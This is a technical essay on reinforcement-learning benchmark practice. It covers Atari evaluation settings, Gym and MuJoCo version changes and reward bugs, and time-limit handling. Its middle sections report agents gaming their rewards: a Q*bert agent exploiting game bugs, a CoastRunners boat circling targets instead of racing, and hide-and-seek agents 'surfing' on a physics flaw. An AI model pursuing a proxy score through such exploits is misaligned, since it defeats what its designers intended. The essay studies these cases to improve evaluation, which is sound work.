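The human baseline for Atari scores is usually a professional games tester, whose results were published with the 2015 version of DQN. Toromanoff and colleagues used world records instead, which exist for 58 of their 61 games. If the tester's score counts as 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%, while the median for Rainbow's published scores is roughly 200%. An agent can therefore be "superhuman" by the usual measure and still score far below a strong player.

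World records are biased in the other direction. A record is the best single game from many attempts by many people, while an agent's score is an average over 100 episodes. Even the record holder's average would be lower than the record. Records are a sensible ceiling, but falling short of one doesn't show that an agent is worse than most people.

The choice of human baseline still affects how researchers describe their results. The 2025 comparison of PPO programs used the tester's scores, and three of its five programs counted as superhuman in half of their runs. Measured against world records, the retrained Rainbow was superhuman in only 3 of 58 games, even with unlimited playing time.

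### The SABER protocol

Toromanoff and colleagues combined the recommendations of Machado and colleagues with their own in a protocol called SABER (Standardized Atari BEnchmark for general Reinforcement learning algorithms). Its rules apply in both training and testing.

| Setting | SABER |
|---|---|
| Sticky actions | Probability 0.25 |
| Lost lives | No signal to the agent; episodes end when the game is over |
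| Actions | All 18 |
| Time without reward | Episode ends after 5 minutes (18,000 frames) |
| Episode length | Unlimited (100 hours in practice) |
| Start | Same state, different random seeds |
| Reported score | Average of 100 consecutive training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames |
| Human reference | World records |

SABER replaces the usual cap on episode length with a limit on time without reward. This ends episodes in which the game has frozen, as can happen in BattleZone, but not those in which the agent can keep scoring indefinitely. A 100-hour episode lasts 21.6 million frames, more than a tenth of the standard training budget. SABER also sorts games into five classes, from "failing" (below 1% of the human world record) to "superhuman" (above 100%).

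When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the earlier recommendations alone, its median fell by 1.59 points and its mean fell from 24.10% to 17.09%. The fall in the median is close to the 1.8 points that separate DQN from Rainbow when both train under the same rules, so the change of settings affected the median about as much as several years of better algorithms did.

That comparison is rough because the gap between DQN and Rainbow was measured in five-minute evaluations and the fall in Rainbow's score in thirty-minute ones. The original Rainbow paper also reported the best policy found during training, whereas the new figure averages the last training episodes, so part of the fall may be due to the change in reporting rather than to harder conditions.

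The effect of playing time is easier to isolate because the researchers recorded scores at 5 and 30 minutes of play in the same training runs. The table also includes Rainbow-IQN, their improved version of Rainbow.

| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
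| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Rainbow with a 30-minute limit has the same median as Rainbow-IQN with a 5-minute limit, so a reader who didn't know the time limits would conclude that the algorithms were equally good. Without a limit, the mean rises much more than the median because the agent can play a few games indefinitely and reach very large scores. SABER caps scores on those games at 200% of the record when it computes the mean. Most games had only one training run. On 14 games with five runs each, the median varied by about 0.2 points between runs, so Rainbow-IQN's advantage over Rainbow in any one row is only slightly larger than the noise.

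### What the Gym names switch on and off

Gym and its successor Gymnasium encode some of these settings in the environment's name. The table uses Pong as the example. Its values come from the Farama Foundation's current Pong page, except for the row on the older form of v5, which comes from the foundation's earlier page, *Atari*. The last column converts the frame skip into a horizon at $\gamma = 0.99$ for an agent with no further wrappers.

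| Name | Frames per action | Sticky actions | Actions | Horizon |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Pong-v0 | 2 to 4, random | 0.25 | Reduced | about 5 s |
| PongDeterministic-v0 | 4 | 0.25 | Reduced | 6.7 s |
| PongNoFrameskip-v0 | 1 | 0.25 | Reduced | 1.7 s |
| Pong-v4 | 2 to 4, random | 0 | Reduced | about 5 s |
| PongDeterministic-v4 | 4 | 0 | Reduced | 6.7 s |
| PongNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 | Reduced | 1.7 s |
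| ALE/Pong-v5, before February 2022 | 5 | 0.25 | All 18 | 8.3 s |
| ALE/Pong-v5, since February 2022 | 4 | 0.25 | Reduced | 6.7 s |

In Atari environment names, "Deterministic" means only that the frame skip is fixed instead of random. PongDeterministic-v0 still has sticky actions, so it is not a deterministic environment. The Farama Foundation's pages have been inconsistent about this, and the older one lists the Deterministic-v0 names with no sticky actions. "NoFrameskip" is equally confusing, because most people who choose it add a wrapper that skips frames.

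According to the Stable-Baselines3 documentation, its Atari wrapper should be applied only to NoFrameskip-v4 environments. `ALE/Pong-v5` already has a frame skip of 4, and applying the wrapper multiplies that by another 4. The agent then acts once every 16 frames, fewer than four times a second, and its horizon grows to 27 seconds.

The two v5 rows describe environments with the same name. The February 2022 release changed v5's frame skip and action set "to align with the post-DQN literature" without raising the version number, although Gym's version numbers were meant to mark such changes. The new action set also departed from the recommendations v5 was supposed to follow, since Machado and colleagues had advised using all 18 actions.

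The wrappers, not these names, determine whether the agent sees greyscale or stacked images, whether training clips rewards, and whether a lost life ends the episode. The emulator can change too. The same February 2022 release fixed the signal that ends an episode in Chopper Command. In the 2025 PPO comparison, the original code scored 841 points on that game, while two newer programs scored more than 5,500. Setting the same time cap did not close the gap, and it is unclear whether the fix explains it.

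### Current practice and the case for it

Current software still uses the DQN pipeline by default. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* describes `AtariVectorEnv`, introduced in 2025, a fast built-in way to run many games at once.

| Default | Stable-Baselines3 wrapper | `AtariVectorEnv` |
|---|---|---|
| Frame skip | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum over two frames | On | On |
| Image | 84 × 84, greyscale | 84 × 84, greyscale |
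| Reward clipping | On | On |
| Episode ends at a lost life | Yes | No |
| Sticky actions | Off | Off |
| Actions | Reduced, from NoFrameskip-v4 | Reduced |
| Time cap | 108,000 frames, from Gymnasium | 108,000 frames |

Practice has clearly split on only one setting, whether to end an episode when the agent loses a life. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* leaves this off and notes that Machado and colleagues advise against it. The parallel library EnvPool leaves both this setting and reward clipping off by default. `AtariVectorEnv` also offers a compromise that signals a termination at each lost life but lets the game continue. The guide says researchers must report using this option because it significantly affects training.

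The main argument for the pipeline is that it makes learning feasible. Toromanoff and colleagues needed nearly a week on one graphics card to train an agent on one game, and more than a year of computing for all 61. Without frame skipping, the network would have to choose four times as many actions to cover the same amount of play. Reward clipping let Mnih and colleagues use one learning rate for seven very different games. Keeping the old defaults also lets researchers compare new results with a decade of earlier ones.

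This defence works best for frame skipping, greyscale, stacking and clipping, which researchers can treat as part of the agent. Machado and colleagues call the time scale of an agent's actions an algorithmic choice. If such a choice hurts the agent, its score on the real game falls, as it does in Bowling. The defence doesn't cover the time cap or the human baseline, because neither helps an agent play better, although a 30-minute limit does save some computing time. Both settings can change a published result by more than a new algorithm does.

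## High scores from bugs in games and simulated physics

Time caps and human baselines can make a score misleading even when the agent plays normally. In other cases, the agent earned its points through behaviour the designers had not planned for. Sometimes a bug let the agent collect points or move in ways the designers never intended. Sometimes the program worked as written, but the reward was a proxy, meaning that it only correlated with what the researchers wanted. Debugging can fix the first problem without changing the reward, but it can't fix a bad proxy.

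### Q\*bert: a million points from one malfunction

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained Atari agents with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. In each round they made 798 randomly altered copies of the network, played one episode with each, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. They didn't clip rewards or end episodes at a lost life, so a policy could gain from large bonuses and from giving up lives.

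On Q\*bert, the method produced two strange policies. In one, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is next to it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, the agent scores for the kill, and the cycle starts again. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the agent lost a life with each jump but earned enough points to win a new one. Their conference version instead describes the trick as a known bug in which the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life.

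In the other policy, the agent completes the first level and then hops between platforms, seemingly at random. The game doesn't advance to the next level, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the time limit. Somebody later reproduced this previously unknown bug on an original Atari console, so the fault is in the game, not the emulator.

The exploit did not always work. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the same network 30 times, starting each episode with up to 30 random "do nothing" actions, and 22 of the runs ended with a low score. The table of results gives this policy 263,242 points, plus or minus 433,050. If 8 runs score $H$ and 22 score $L$, then

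$$\text{mean} = \frac{8H + 22L}{30}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\tfrac{8}{30}\cdot\tfrac{22}{30}}\,(H-L) \approx 0.44\,(H-L)$$

The published figures fit $H \approx 981{,}000$ and $L \approx 2{,}000$, so the agent probably never got a score equal to the average. The median would be a few thousand points, well below the 16,673 that an agent from another training run of the same algorithm scored almost every time.

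The choice of summary also affects the paper's comparison between algorithms. The researchers compared this policy with one from a rival evolution strategy, which scored 12,775 in all 30 tests, and counted a significant win for their own method. But their significance test uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps. If the 22 poor runs all fell below 12,775, as seems likely, the rival won 73% of the pairings and the significant result favoured the rival. That would change their method's record over all eight games from 9 wins and 7 losses to 8 of each.

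Sticky actions would make a precisely timed sequence like this less reliable, but a policy that can react to the screen and try again could still exploit the bug.

### CoastRunners: a boat that never finishes the race

OpenAI ran the boat-racing game CoastRunners on Universe, its platform for training agents on existing software. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

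The trained agent found a lagoon where three targets reappear shortly after a boat hits them. It circled there, timing each lap to hit the targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players. OpenAI says nobody could reach that score by completing the course normally. The 20% is a rough figure because OpenAI published no raw scores and did not say how many people played.

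The code had no error. Reappearing targets are harmless with human players, who already know that the point of a race is to finish. An agent learns only from the reward, and it can score more by circling a lagoon where the targets reappear than by hitting the fixed number of targets on the way to the finish.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is an extra reward that guides an agent towards a goal it would otherwise seldom reach. OpenAI's first-hand account is that the points were the game's own score, so no researcher added them, but the mathematics is the same. A shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that it equals the change in some function $\Phi$ of the state, such as the fraction of the course completed. The discounted total over an episode of $T$ steps is then

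$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Everything between the first and last state cancels. If $\Phi$ is zero in the final state, the total extra reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every route, so it cannot favour one policy over another. A boat that goes backwards loses what it gained by going forwards. The CoastRunners targets work differently because the agent can collect them again without losing the points it already earned.

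### Hide-and-seek: exploiting the physics

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a game of hide-and-seek in MuJoCo with one to three agents on each team. Agents could push boxes and ramps and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward.

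The teams trained against each other and went through six stages of strategy. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building shelters from boxes. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers began using ramps to climb in, and 10 million after that, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage.

After 380 million episodes, the seekers began to "surf". A seeker moved a box next to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the shelter. A real person can't do this, because someone who stands on a box and pulls it also pushes back on it just as hard with their feet. In the simulation, an agent moved by applying a force to itself, even when it wasn't touching the ground, and any box it was gripping moved with it. The mistake was in the environment's rule for movement,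 since MuJoCo calculated the motion correctly from the forces it was given.

The hiders responded by locking every box before they built a shelter. Small teams often ran out of time, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned the defence. The researchers did not change the movement rule.

Agents also exploited the edges of the arena and the contact physics. In rare cases, hiders learned to pick up a box and run away with it forever, according to Packt Hub's report on OpenAI's announcement. Hiders also used the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena, and seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. To stop agents running away, Baker and colleagues gave a reward of −10 to any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square. In a simpler version of the game, they also penalised agents for taking objects out of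 the arena.

Such a penalty can change more than the behaviour it targets. In a related game in which hiders guarded food, the researchers tried several penalties for going near the walls. With no penalty, the hiders' main strategy emerged in half as many training steps, and one hider finished inside the fort instead of outside it.

### Matching the repair to the fault

| Behaviour | Fault | Suitable repair |
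|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert: blinking platforms | Error in the game | Detect the stuck level and end the episode |
| Q\*bert: jumping off with an enemy | Error, if the jump should cost a life | Deduct the life |
| CoastRunners: circling | Proxy reward | Reward finishing the race |
| Hide-and-seek: surfing | Wrong movement rule | Apply force only on the ground |
| Hide-and-seek: running away | Reward ignores the arena's limits | Penalise leaving, as the researchers did |
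| Hide-and-seek: launching from ramps | Inaccurate contact physics | More accurate or randomised physics |

Patching works when someone knows the bug and controls the code. Patching Q\*bert would make the game differ from the 1980s cartridge, and new scores would no longer be comparable with those already published. A patch also removes only the exploit that somebody noticed. Baker and colleagues found that their agents were very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies, and left building environments without such inaccuracies to future research.

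Rewarding only the outcome removes the gap between score and finishing the race that the CoastRunners agent exploited, but an agent that starts by steering at random may never finish and so never receive a reward to learn from. OpenAI spent months failing to train simulated robots to pick up and place objects before it developed Hindsight Experience Replay. This method learns from a success-or-failure reward by treating the place where the object ended up as if it had been the goal. For CoastRunners, OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, having people rate episodes, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It warned that an inferred reward could also be wrong.

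Rewarding the outcome doesn't prevent agents from exploiting faulty physics. The hide-and-seek reward depended only on whether a seeker could see a hider, which is the object of the game, but the seekers still learned to surf on boxes. The code that computes the reward can also be faulty, as it was in some MuJoCo locomotion tasks.

An exploit can also go unnoticed, because a score 20% above human players looks like ordinary success. The researchers identified the Q\*bert exploits by watching the agents play, and a spread of scores larger than their average is a good reason to watch. Summary statistics are less dependable than watching. Baker and colleagues tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps, but surfing showed up only as a slight increase in box movement. Nobody can watch 380 million episodes, so it makes sense to look first at the highest-scoring ones and at any sudden change in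 the training curves.

### Randomising the physics

An agent that trains in a single simulator can come to depend on that simulator's exact friction, mass or timing. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied these properties during training. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target, and drew new physical parameters $\mu$ from a distribution $\rho_\mu$ for each episode. The policy then maximises its average return over many versions of the physics:

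$$J(\pi) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\mu}\Big[\,\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\tau}\big[R(\tau)\,\big|\,\pi,\mu\big]\Big]$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward in an episode $\tau$ of policy $\pi$ under physics $\mu$. A trick that works at only one value of friction fails in most episodes, so it adds little to this average.

The researchers randomised 95 parameters. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times, and the puck's mass from 0.1 to 0.4 kg. They also varied the height of the table, the delay between actions and the noise in the sensors. For a Gymnasium robot, a simplified wrapper that randomises friction and damping looks like this:

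```python
class RandomPhysics(gym.Wrapper):
    def __init__(self, env):
        super().__init__(env)
        m = env.unwrapped.model
        self.friction = m.geom_friction.copy()
        self.damping = m.dof_damping.copy()

    def reset(self, **kwargs):
        obs, info = self.env.reset(**kwargs)
        m, rng = self.env.unwrapped.model, self.np_random
        f = np.exp(rng.uniform(np.log(0.5), np.log(2)))
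        d = np.exp(rng.uniform(np.log(0.2), np.log(20), m.nv))
        m.geom_friction[:] = self.friction * f
        m.dof_damping[:] = self.damping * d
        return obs, info
```

The logarithms make halving a value as likely as doubling it. Peng and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm without further training.

| Policy | Success, randomised simulator | Success, real arm | Real trials |
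|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Memory, randomised training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last 8 states and actions as input, randomised training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomised training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, fixed physics | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The two memoryless networks differ only in whether their training was randomised, and the gap between 67% and 0% is too large to be luck even with so few trials. Memory probably helps because it lets a network work out from the puck's first movements how heavy or slippery the puck is. Randomised delays and sensor noise mattered most. Without randomised delays, the success rate of the network with memory fell from 89% to 29%, and without sensor noise it fell to 25%.

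Peng and colleagues say they developed their method partly because policies tend to exploit a simulator's quirks, but their experiment doesn't measure exploits. They had done little to calibrate the simulator, so the policy trained on fixed physics may have failed because the real arm moved differently from the simulated one. The results are good evidence that randomisation helps policies transfer to a real robot, but only indirect evidence that it prevents exploits.

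Randomisation also can't remove a fault present in every version of the environment. In hide-and-seek, the researchers varied the walls, boxes, team sizes and starting positions, but surfing still appeared because the movement rule never changed. The agents reached all six stages only when the walls were random, and reached two when everything was fixed. Varied layouts apparently gave the agents more chances to find the flaw.

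OpenAI reports that randomised physics made training about three times slower. *Auto-Tuned Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2021) found that randomising around badly chosen starting values can also make transfer to the real task harder.

### Whether an exploit is legitimate play

Some would say these agents did nothing wrong, since they were trained to maximise a score and did so. Researchers have sometimes welcomed the results. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list finding bugs among their contributions. Bowen Baker, who led the hide-and-seek project, told Quanta Magazine (*Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*) that surfing was unexpected but "exciting" when it appeared.

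When an agent exploits a bug, the mistake belongs to whoever wrote the environment, because the agent has no access to the designer's intentions except through the reward. Whether the designers expected a behavior is also a poor test of whether it is a bug or a clever strategy. The best evolved policy for Breakout digs a hole at the side of the wall and sends the ball through it, which is unusual but within the rules. In the food-guarding game, the hiders shoved the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had hoped for a large fort around the food, but the hiders did not exploit any flaw in the physics.

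But the objection to memorised Atari scores applies here too, because a legal exploit can still make a score worthless as evidence about anything beyond the game. OpenAI included CoastRunners to measure how well agents race, and a high score from circling in a lagoon is no evidence of that. Surfing is fair evidence that competition pushes agents to find new strategies, which was the main subject of the hide-and-seek paper. It is poor support for the paper's further claim that the skills are physically grounded, because surfing depends on a force that a real body could not produce.

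## MuJoCo and Gym: reward bugs and silent version changes

Unlike the flaws in Q\*bert and hide-and-seek, which agents had to discover, several errors in the MuJoCo robot tasks affected every agent from the first step of training. They included inputs that were always zero, a penalty that was never applied, and time limits that learning code wrongly treated as failures. The programs still ran and produced plausible scores.

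### The locomotion reward

Most of the walking and running tasks use some version of this reward:

$$r_t = w_f\,\frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{\Delta t} + h_t - w_a\lVert a_t\rVert^2 - w_c\lVert F_t\rVert^2$$

The first term is forward speed, where $x$ is the robot's position along the track and $\Delta t$ is the time between actions. The healthy bonus $h_t$ is a fixed reward for each step on which the robot stays upright. The control cost grows with the forces $a_t$ the agent applies at the joints, and the contact cost grows with the external forces $F_t$ on the robot, such as the impact of a foot on the ground. The default values come from the Farama Foundation's *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages.

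| Setting | Ant-v5 | Humanoid-v5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forward weight $w_f$ | 1 | 1.25 |
| Healthy bonus per step | 1 | 5 |
| Control weight $w_a$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Contact weight $w_c$ | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| Healthy height of the torso | 0.2 to 1.0 m | 1.0 to 2.0 m |
| Time between actions | 0.05 s | 0.015 s |
| Time limit | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |

Ant, a four-legged robot, gets 1,000 points for standing still for a whole episode. Walking at 1 metre per second adds another 1,000 before penalties. Humanoid gets about 5,000 for standing still and would have to run at 4 metres per second to get another 5,000 from its speed. A Humanoid score of 5,000 therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned anything beyond balancing.

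### How Ant lost its contact forces

Ant-v2 and Ant-v3 give the agent 111 numbers. The first 27 describe the robot's posture and movement. The other 84 are three contact forces and three contact torques for each of 14 bodies: the ground, the torso and three segments in each leg.

MuJoCo 2.0 stopped computing these contact forces by default. Gym's code kept reading the same array, which now held only zeros, so the agent observed zeros and the contact cost was always zero. Nothing crashed because the observation still had 111 numbers, and the reward still looked reasonable. The environment's name stayed the same because the change was in the simulator, not in Gym.

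In June 2019, a user reported the zeros in a GitHub thread, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*. Another user confirmed that Humanoid had the same problem and pointed out that the reward now depended on the MuJoCo version. The maintainers responded by requiring an older MuJoCo for these environments, though users could override the requirement.

One participant then asked whether published results from MuJoCo 2.0 could still be trusted. Another replied that comparing them with results from older versions was pointless, but that comparing two methods on the same version was still valid. The first participant worried that papers might rank one algorithm above another that was better under MuJoCo 1.5. Both points hold. A comparison under MuJoCo 2.0 is fair, but the task has 84 useless inputs, which some algorithms may ignore better than others.

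The problem remained in February 2022, when JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, ran 10 million random steps with MuJoCo 2.1.0 and found that all 84 contact-force values stayed at zero. By then, installation instructions directed people to that version, and Gym's warning message advised upgrading from Ant-v2 to Ant-v3, which had the same fault. When JamesKCS went back to MuJoCo 1.5, 54 of the 84 values varied over 1 million steps. The other 30, for the ground and the four leg segments nearest the torso, still stayed at zero.

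JamesKCS's check is easy to run on any environment with numerical observations:

```python
obs, info = env.reset(seed=0)
low, high = obs.copy(), obs.copy()
for _ in range(10_000):
    obs, r, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(env.action_space.sample())
    low, high = np.minimum(low, obs), np.maximum(high, obs)
    if terminated or truncated:
        obs, info = env.reset()
print("inputs that never changed:", np.flatnonzero(low == high))
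```

Somebody still has to interpret the result, since the check would have flagged 30 inputs on a working Ant.

The missing contact cost probably mattered less than the missing inputs. Ant limits each force value to between −1 and 1, so at the current default weight the contact cost can't exceed $84 \times 0.0005 = 0.042$ per step. Over a full episode that is at most 42 points, compared with 1,000 from the healthy bonus.

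### Optional in version 4, restored in version 5

Version 4 moved the environments to a new MuJoCo programming interface, which let the developers repair the contact forces. They still left the forces out unless the user set `use_contact_forces=True`, because agents had done worse with them in a test.

That test was faulty. In a discussion archived by Lightrun as *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a contributor pointed out in late 2022 that the two sets of runs had used different reward functions. Turning on the contact forces also turned on the contact cost, so the same behaviour would have scored lower. A maintainer agreed that the original justification was wrong and apologised. He also noted that agents had learned successfully without contact forces, which suggests that a policy needs little information for these tasks.

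The maintainers' first plan was to explain the difference in the documentation and avoid creating a version 5. They eventually did create one, and released it with Gymnasium 1.0.0. It includes contact forces and the contact cost by default, and drops the six values for the ground because they were always zero. The name "Ant" has therefore covered at least four different default tasks:

| Environment | Inputs | Contact forces among them | Contact cost |
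|---|---:|---|---|
| Ant-v2 or v3, MuJoCo 1.5 | 111 | 84 | Charged |
| Ant-v2 or v3, MuJoCo 2.0 or 2.1.0 | 111 | 84, all zero | Always zero |
| Ant-v4 | 27 | None | None |
| Ant-v4, `use_contact_forces=True` | 111 | 84 | Charged |
| Ant-v5 | 105 | 78 | Charged |

Other libraries can add to the confusion. According to EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, its environments follow Gymnasium's v4 and v5, but it still accepts the old v2 and v3 names as aliases, so someone who asks for Ant-v3 doesn't get the program most papers mean by that name.

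### Other corrections in version 5

| Environment | Error before v5 | In v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, Humanoid | Healthy bonus paid on every step, even to a fallen robot | Paid only to a healthy robot |
| Humanoid | Contact cost always zero in v4 | Charged again, with v3's defaults |
| Walker2d | Friction of 0.9 on the right foot and 1.9 on the left | 1.9 on both |
| Ant | Control cost in the log sometimes showed the contact cost | Correct value |
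| Ant, Humanoid | Logged position one simulation step behind | Current position |

By default, an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the first error gave a fallen robot only one undeserved bonus, worth 1 point for Ant and 5 for Humanoid. But that bonus came on the step that matters most for learning to stay up. The learning target for an action that makes the robot fall is just the last reward, which the error raised. The Farama Foundation reports that agents learn faster after the correction.

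The effect of Humanoid's missing contact cost is harder to estimate because the foundation describes the cap on that cost in two ways. In its list of settings, the cap of 10 applies to the cost itself, so a hard impact could incur a penalty twice the healthy bonus. In its formula, the cap applies before the cost is multiplied by its weight, so the cost could never exceed 0.000005 and leaving it out would make no practical difference.

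Walker2d's reward is correct, but its dynamics have a fault that makes one of the robot's feet slippery. The robot can still learn to walk, and a lopsided gait doesn't look like a bug to someone who expects simulated robots to walk oddly.

The wrong log entries didn't affect training, because the agent still received the correct total reward, but they could mislead researchers trying to understand it. Researchers break a reward into its parts when they suspect that an agent is getting most of its reward from one term. In Ant, they could have mistaken the contact cost for the control cost, because it was logged under that name. In some other environments, the logged control cost was missing its weight.

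The foundation reports that removing the always-zero inputs from Ant, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup made training 5–7% faster with Stable-Baselines3's version of PPO. The speedup is in computing time and doesn't measure how well the trained agents perform.

### AntMaze: a reward that was always zero

The locomotion reward pays something at every step, so one wrong term only shifts the score. An error in a reward that arrives only on success can remove the whole signal. AntMaze places the Ant robot in a maze with a goal to reach. With the setting `continuing_task=True`, the episode carries on after the robot reaches the goal and a new goal appears. The code did these things in the wrong order, as this simplified version shows:

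```python
# before: the goal moves first, so the robot is never at the goal
if reached(ant, goal):
    goal = new_goal()
reward = float(reached(ant, goal))

# corrected: the reward comes first
reward = float(reached(ant, goal))
if reached(ant, goal):
    goal = new_goal()
```

In AntMaze, the reward was zero for the full episode whether or not the ant reached the goal, according to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics package. AntMaze v4 corrected this in September 2023. The same release fixed a check on starting positions that had ignored the scale of the maze, which meant the ant could begin an episode in a state that should have ended it.

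An agent that never finds the goal also scores zero, and researchers expect that in a difficult maze, so they couldn't tell a broken reward from a hard task by looking at a flat learning curve. A test that puts the ant next to the goal, moves it there and checks that the reward is positive would have found the error without any training. The release also added a separate `success` entry to the log, which researchers can compare with the reward.

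### Time limits that look like failure

Before Gym 0.26, learning code received the same `done` flag whether a walking robot fell or reached the 1,000-step limit. Much of that code assumed zero future reward in both cases, even though a robot that reached the limit could have kept walking.

Suppose that a robot earns 1 point per step and never falls. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the true value of its situation is

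$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

On an ordinary step, the learning target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, which is correct. If the code treats the cut-off as a real end, the target on the last step is 1. The robot may be in the same posture at step 500 and step 1,000, and its observation doesn't include the time, so the network has to fit both 100 and 1 to what looks like the same state.

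To see what it settles on, assume that all steps look alike and that one in every $T$ is a cut-off. The estimate $v$ then satisfies

$$v = 1 + 0.99\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)v$$

which gives about 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps and 67 for episodes of 200. The shorter the training episodes, the more the agent underestimates the value of staying upright.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues studied the error with PPO on Gym's MuJoCo tasks. They noticed that it gets worse as agents improve, because a robot that falls after 50 steps never reaches the time limit, while a good one reaches it in every episode. In Walker2d and Humanoid, standard PPO at first performed as well as a version that was given the remaining time, but then levelled off.

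Their remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If the limit is only there to reset the robot and vary its experience, the learning code should treat the last step like any other. With this change, an agent trained on Hopper (a one-legged robot) in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. On Hopper and Walker2d, agents trained this way on 300-step episodes significantly outperformed standard PPO, which the researchers also trained with the usual 1,000-step limit. In a task of pushing a cube to one target after another, they trained agents for 50 steps per episode and tested them for 1,000, and the gap between the two methods was again large.

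If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent can wait for no reward or jump for 1 point into a trap, where it loses 1 point on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last moment and jump, which an agent that can't see the remaining time can't learn. On Hopper with a 300-step limit, the agent that saw the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end. That works when the task lasts a fixed time, but it is useless for a robot that has to keep going.

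Without the clock or discounting, PPO's training often failed badly. Some Hopper agents learned to stay in place and collect the healthy bonus.

The error also interferes with experience replay, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from random samples of them. Cut-offs happen in different states as the agent improves, so old samples conflict with new ones. An earlier paper had found that a large store could badly hurt learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in a small grid world, averaging over 30 runs, and found that the size of the store made almost no difference once they handled the time limit correctly.

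Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that many agents did reasonably well despite the error. Some environments have time limits so long that agents rarely reach them, and some observations contain hints about the time, such as the distance covered. Showing the agent the time also has a drawback, because in an environment with a fixed start and no randomness, the agent can then choose every action from the time alone. Sticky actions were meant to defeat this kind of open-loop policy.

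### Splitting the "done" flag

When a time limit stopped an episode, Gym did record the cause, in an entry called `TimeLimit.truncated` in the `info` dictionary returned with each step. Few people knew about it, because the documentation didn't explain it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* recounts that in July 2022, Gym's maintainers checked the first four tutorials that Google returned for "DQN tutorial". Only the one from TensorFlow Agents, a Google library, handled time limits correctly. Google's developers had seen the problem and designed their own interface, which returns the discount factor at each step instead of `done`.

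The maintainers considered copying that design, or using a version of `done` that carried the extra information but otherwise behaved as before. They rejected both because old code would have kept running and making the same mistake. Gym 0.26 instead returned `terminated` and `truncated` separately, so `step` gave five values where old programs expected four, and those programs stopped with an error on their first step. The maintainers made the change inconvenient on purpose. The Ant bug had lasted for years partly because it didn't make programs fail.

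The correction in the learning code is one word:

```python
# wrong when a time limit ends the episode
target = reward + gamma * (1 - done) * next_value

# right
target = reward + gamma * (1 - terminated) * next_value
```

The error makes programmers look at their old code, but they can still undo the split by writing `done = terminated or truncated` and keeping the rest of the program. That line is correct for deciding when to call `reset` but wrong in the first formula above. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* presents it as a simple migration that works for many cases, then gives a better one that keeps the two flags separate. A user later reported on GitHub that a DQN tutorial agent used the merged flag.

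The environment's author also has to decide which flag applies. The foundation treats an episode as truncated when a robot leaves its permitted area, because it considers the boundary a physical restriction rather than part of the task. It treats the end of a fixed-length task as termination and recommends including the remaining time in the observation.

### Which results can be compared

The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page compares training performance between versions:

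| Versions | Comparison |
|---|---|
| v2 and v3 | Identical with the same settings |
| v2 or v3 and v4 | Comparable, except for Ant and the Humanoid tasks |
| v4 and v5 | Identical for HalfCheetah and close for Pusher; different for most others |

The comparison of v4 with v5 lists Swimmer under both the identical and the close tasks. The first row also needs a qualification, because Gym 0.21 slightly changed the Humanoid robot while keeping the names v2 and v3. The foundation says that results from before and after that release are not comparable. The Atari v5 settings also changed without a new name.

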